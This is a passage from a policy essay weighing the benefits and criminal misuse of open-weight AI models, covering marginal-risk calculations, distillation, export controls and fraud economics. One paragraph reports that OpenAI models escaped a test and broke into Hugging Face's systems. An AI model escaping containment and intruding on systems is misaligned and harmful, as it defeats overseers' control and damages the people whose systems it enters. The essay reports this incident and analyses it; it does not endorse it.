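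The formula assumes that harm begins at its full rate. In practice, harm starts lower because criminals need time to turn a model into products, but a five-month delay postpones all the later harm as well as the harm of the first months. Suppose monthly harm would grow by one unit each month for ten months and then stay at ten units. The first five months add up to only 15 units, but if criminals start five months later, total harm two years after the original release date is 50 units lower, which equals five months at the full rate. Hosted accounts would make this reduction smaller, as before.

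An early rival also reduces the losses from waiting. If an equal open-weight model appears after five months, legitimate users wait only five months for one, and those who are happy with a hosted model lose little. Suppose that each month of delay prevents $20 million in criminal harm but deprives legitimate users of $30 million in benefits. The net loss is then $50 million if the delay lasts five months and $120 million if it lasts 12. If the delay prevented more harm than it took away in benefits, a longer lead would increase the net gain in the same way.

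The calculation also assumes that other developers' decisions are fixed. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each publishes because the other two are about to. Each is right that its own release adds almost nothing, yet criminals get the model immediately. If all three waited a year, they would avoid 4.8 months' worth of harm. Marginal risk is a sensible test for one company, but it can miss the combined effect of several releases.

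### The case for publishing

The argument from marginal risk became prominent in 2024. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that research on misuse often failed to compare open models with closed ones or with existing tools such as search engines. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made the same comparison in a report that July. It found too little evidence to justify restricting weights and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. In the chapter *Geopolitical Considerations*, the NTIA warned that restrictions could prompt other countries to limit open-source systems, which would further fragment the internet.

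The main statement of the case for open weights in 2026 is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose original signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike. It argues that open weights increase competition, let customers control their own data and let many people find and fix a model's faults. It admits that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Google and OpenAI soon signed too, leaving Anthropic the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both have a commercial interest in their position.

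Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports the argument about defence. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When hosted models' safeguards blocked an analysis of the attack, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Uren reports that the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the job would normally have taken days, and no sensitive data left the company. Developers of hosted models can relax their restrictions for vetted defenders, as OpenAI has begun to do, but that would not help a company that can't send its data to anyone else or that discovers a break-in before it has been vetted.

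In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with much of the letter but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Whether broad access helps defenders more may well depend on the crime. A software maker can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but no update can protect people from romance scams.

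Supporters of release also point out that criminals misuse hosted models. The models that the hacker in Addis Ababa used, for example, flagged only ten of his requests. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. Ease of use matters a great deal for commercial crime, because most buyers of phishing kits and chatbots could not commit these crimes without them. But a seller needs to find only one way to get the ability in order to supply it to those buyers.

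In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts that Anthropic's concerns about hacking are credible, but raises the related objection that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. Testing only the most capable models, as Amodei proposes, would partly address the concern about favouring large companies. The requirements would still be a heavier burden for a small company that trained a very capable model than for Google.

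### The case for restraint

The strongest argument for restraint is that nobody can undo a release. AISI says that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, though it also values open weights and uses them in some of its own safety research. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies continued to circulate after it was withdrawn. An unnecessary delay loses a developer some time, but a mistaken release can't be corrected. Critics can reply that every release is irreversible, so this argument alone would justify waiting forever. The argument is stronger when tests leave serious doubt about what a model can do.

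Published models can also become more dangerous with time. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this raised the model's score on ExploitBench from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, although Z.ai had not set out to improve its attacks by so much. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another organisation with enough skill and computing power could have done something similar and published the result. Tests on release day may therefore understate what criminals will eventually get from a model.

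Publishing the weights also deprives investigators of information, such as the account records that Guru and colleagues studied. A provider that bans a scam company can warn others about the company's methods. Because hosted providers publish only part of what they know, the public loses less information than the police do.

In August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI signed the Nvidia letter, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* countered by pointing to Kimi K3's failure in the British and American browser tests. That reply was fair at the time, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since done much better.

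For most fraud, the case for publishing weights is stronger, because scammers already get what they need from hosted models. The case for restraint has grown stronger for hacking during 2026 as open-weight models have improved.

### How distillation shortens the gap

Rivals can use a developer's model to catch up even if its weights are secret. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anyone with enough accounts can collect answers from a hosted model. Amodei says distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models.

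Others think distillation matters less. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted it could explain Kimi K3's performance, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who believes changes in training are making it less important. The Nvidia letter defends ordinary distillation as a common technique and calls for narrowly targeted laws against unlawful copying.

Distillation reduces G, the gap in the formula. If stricter account checks limited distillation and lengthened the gap from five months to eight, a 12-month delay would avoid 3.2 months' worth of harm instead of two. If Ball and Lambert are right, such checks would hardly change the gap. Neither side says how many months distillation saves. A rival also doesn't need to distil a model if it can download the weights and train them further.

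### What developers and hosts do now

DeepSeek published a policy for releasing weights in December 2026, five months after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* had given it, xAI and Mistral failing grades for safety. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers. DeepSeek can publish a model weaker than the strongest open-weight model. A model that equals or beats the strongest one needs further analysis, protective measures and approval. DeepSeek must document that a model that reaches the global frontier is safely below the company's "red lines" before publishing it. The company assesses hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control each separately, and tests models without the safeguards of its hosted service.

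This is close to a marginal-risk test and has the same weakness. Whenever any company releases a new strongest open-weight model, the baseline rises, and the next equally capable model faces fewer conditions. The top tier may also rarely apply. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro led their open-weight rivals in hacking but trailed the best closed models by several months, so both would probably have been in the middle tier under DeepSeek's rules.

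Commercial reasons can matter as much as safety in decisions about releasing weights. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own servers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks it did so mainly for business reasons, since Alibaba sells cloud computing. Alibaba resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8 and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Meta may be moving away from open release. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that one of Meta's models was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form.

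Platforms that distribute weights enforce their rules unevenly, as when Hugging Face removed only one of several models advertised for hacking.

### Law in the United States, Europe and China

The strictest American action so far has restricted hosted models. In January 2025 the government introduced export controls on the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and in May it began to withdraw the rule, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for all its customers.

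In July, American officials threatened sanctions against Chinese companies over distillation, and some reportedly considered banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposes such a ban partly because the people most likely to misuse the models are not legitimate American businesses. The ban would raise costs for honest companies without removing criminals' copies. Limits on American developers would miss most of the supply. Chinese open-weight models account for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, according to a July 2026 article in Lawfare. Any licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends including free speech protections either way.

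Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop its own safer open-weight models. These could win over companies that now use Chinese models, but criminals would have no reason to switch unless the American models were also better or cheaper for their purposes.

The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from many of its duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which depends on their abilities or the computing power used to train them. Developers of models that pose systemic risk have to assess and reduce it. De Gregorio notes that the Act applies to any model made available in the EU, for example through Hugging Face, so it also covers Chinese developers. In May 2025, before the EU had finished its code of practice, he argued that many of the expected measures, such as monitoring how people use a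 model, stop working once the weights are public. He prefers controls on specific abilities, such as reliably writing attacks on critical flaws, to controls on whole models.

China has so far allowed its companies to publish model weights, though Webster is sure that the government could stop them. Publishing has won users and goodwill abroad for Chinese technology. Webster also suggests that officials expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give the government time to block a release.

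On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software flaws. Almost any good coding model can do both to some degree, so the effect depends on how broadly officials define these technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover access through websites and apps, or technology that is already public. Exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licences, which suggests they would still need a licence to export restricted technology. Consultation closed on 15 November. If the final rules stopped Chinese developers from publishing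 their best hacking models, G would rise for everyone else, and a delay by an American or European developer would be worth more.

### Payments, hosting, laundering and arrests

Governments can also make crime less profitable through payment controls, which don't limit anyone's access to AI. These controls work best against established criminals, while limits on AI work best against newcomers. The phisher who already steals more logins than the 20 a month he has time to exploit would earn nothing extra by stealing even more with a better model. But if banks blocked enough transfers to cut the accounts he could exploit to 15, his income would fall from $10,000 to $7,500. The banks' limit would not affect the beginner who steals only five logins, but keeping the better model from him would hold his income at $2,500 instead of $5,000.

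Ransomware groups are sensitive to payments too. By the earlier calculation, if AI halved the cost of an attack, a fall of just over one percentage point in the share of victims who pay would cancel the gain. Working backups could lower the share by that much even if no one identified the attackers or their model.

Taking down a criminal service gains about as much time as delaying a model release. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren tracks several services disrupted by Operation Endgame, an international police campaign. The malware service Bumblebee was back after five months, SystemBC within three and DanaBot within six. But police can repeat a takedown, as they did with Bumblebee in 2025, while a developer can delay a given release only once. Takedowns also do very little harm to legitimate users. However, each takedown hits a single service, and customers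 can move to another, whereas a delay affects every criminal who lacks an alternative to the model.

Arrests can have longer-lasting effects if a group depends on a few people. Prosecutors link the hacking group Scattered Spider to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransoms, but several security companies thought only two to four people drove its activities. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two of its leading members to five and a half years each. But police have to identify suspects first, and they can rarely arrest those in countries that won't cooperate.

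Action against launderers would affect ransomware, phishing and scam compounds together, since all three need to move money. But launderers easily find new customers and platforms, as Huione's vendors did after their marketplace closed. Stricter payment checks also inconvenience honest customers, just as withholding a model does. Even so, these measures target steps that already limit criminals' income, and they work whether the criminal uses Claude, Qwen or no AI. Uren goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle". That seems too strong for a model with a long lead, because a delay of even a few months could give defenders time to fix the worst flaws.

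### Rare, severe attacks

The limits on criminal income matter less when the attacker doesn't need to be paid. In July 2026 a hacker failed to extort money from Romania's land registry and then wiped its entire database and backups. A week later notaries still could not record property sales. Once the extortion had failed, the hacker didn't need a launderer to do this damage. Terrorists don't need one either, and saturation does not protect their victims, because a single successful attack may be enough.

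Evidence of harm also appears sooner for fraud than for rare, very costly attacks. If a newly published model added $100 million a year to fraud losses, banks and police would probably see signs of it within months. If it instead raised the yearly chance of an attack costing $100 billion from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss would rise by the same amount, but the chance of ten years without such an attack would fall only from 99 to 98 per cent. Officials could therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without an attack about whether the release had been safe.

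The argument that hosted models are also misused is weaker for biological weapons. Providers find it hard to recognise a romance scammer, but they can watch closely for requests about biological weapons, so hosted accounts might meet only a tenth of the demand instead of 60 per cent. A delay overtaken after five months would then avoid 4.5 months of risk rather than two. Amodei worries especially about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years. A few months' delay would not be enough time to prepare those defences, so a developer that took this risk seriously might have to withhold the weights, or find a reliable way to remove the relevant knowledge, until defences improved.

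Webster's scepticism about hacking applies to these attacks as well. The people who used Mythos to find so many flaws were skilled and had a great deal of computing power, and he asks how many hostile groups have the motive, skill and resources and lack only a better model. Publishing adds little risk if there are no such groups, but if there is even one, the harm could exceed years of ordinary fraud. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) therefore study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack.

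Withholding a model's weights achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because it would be in danger too. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not agreed on common rules for publishing weights.
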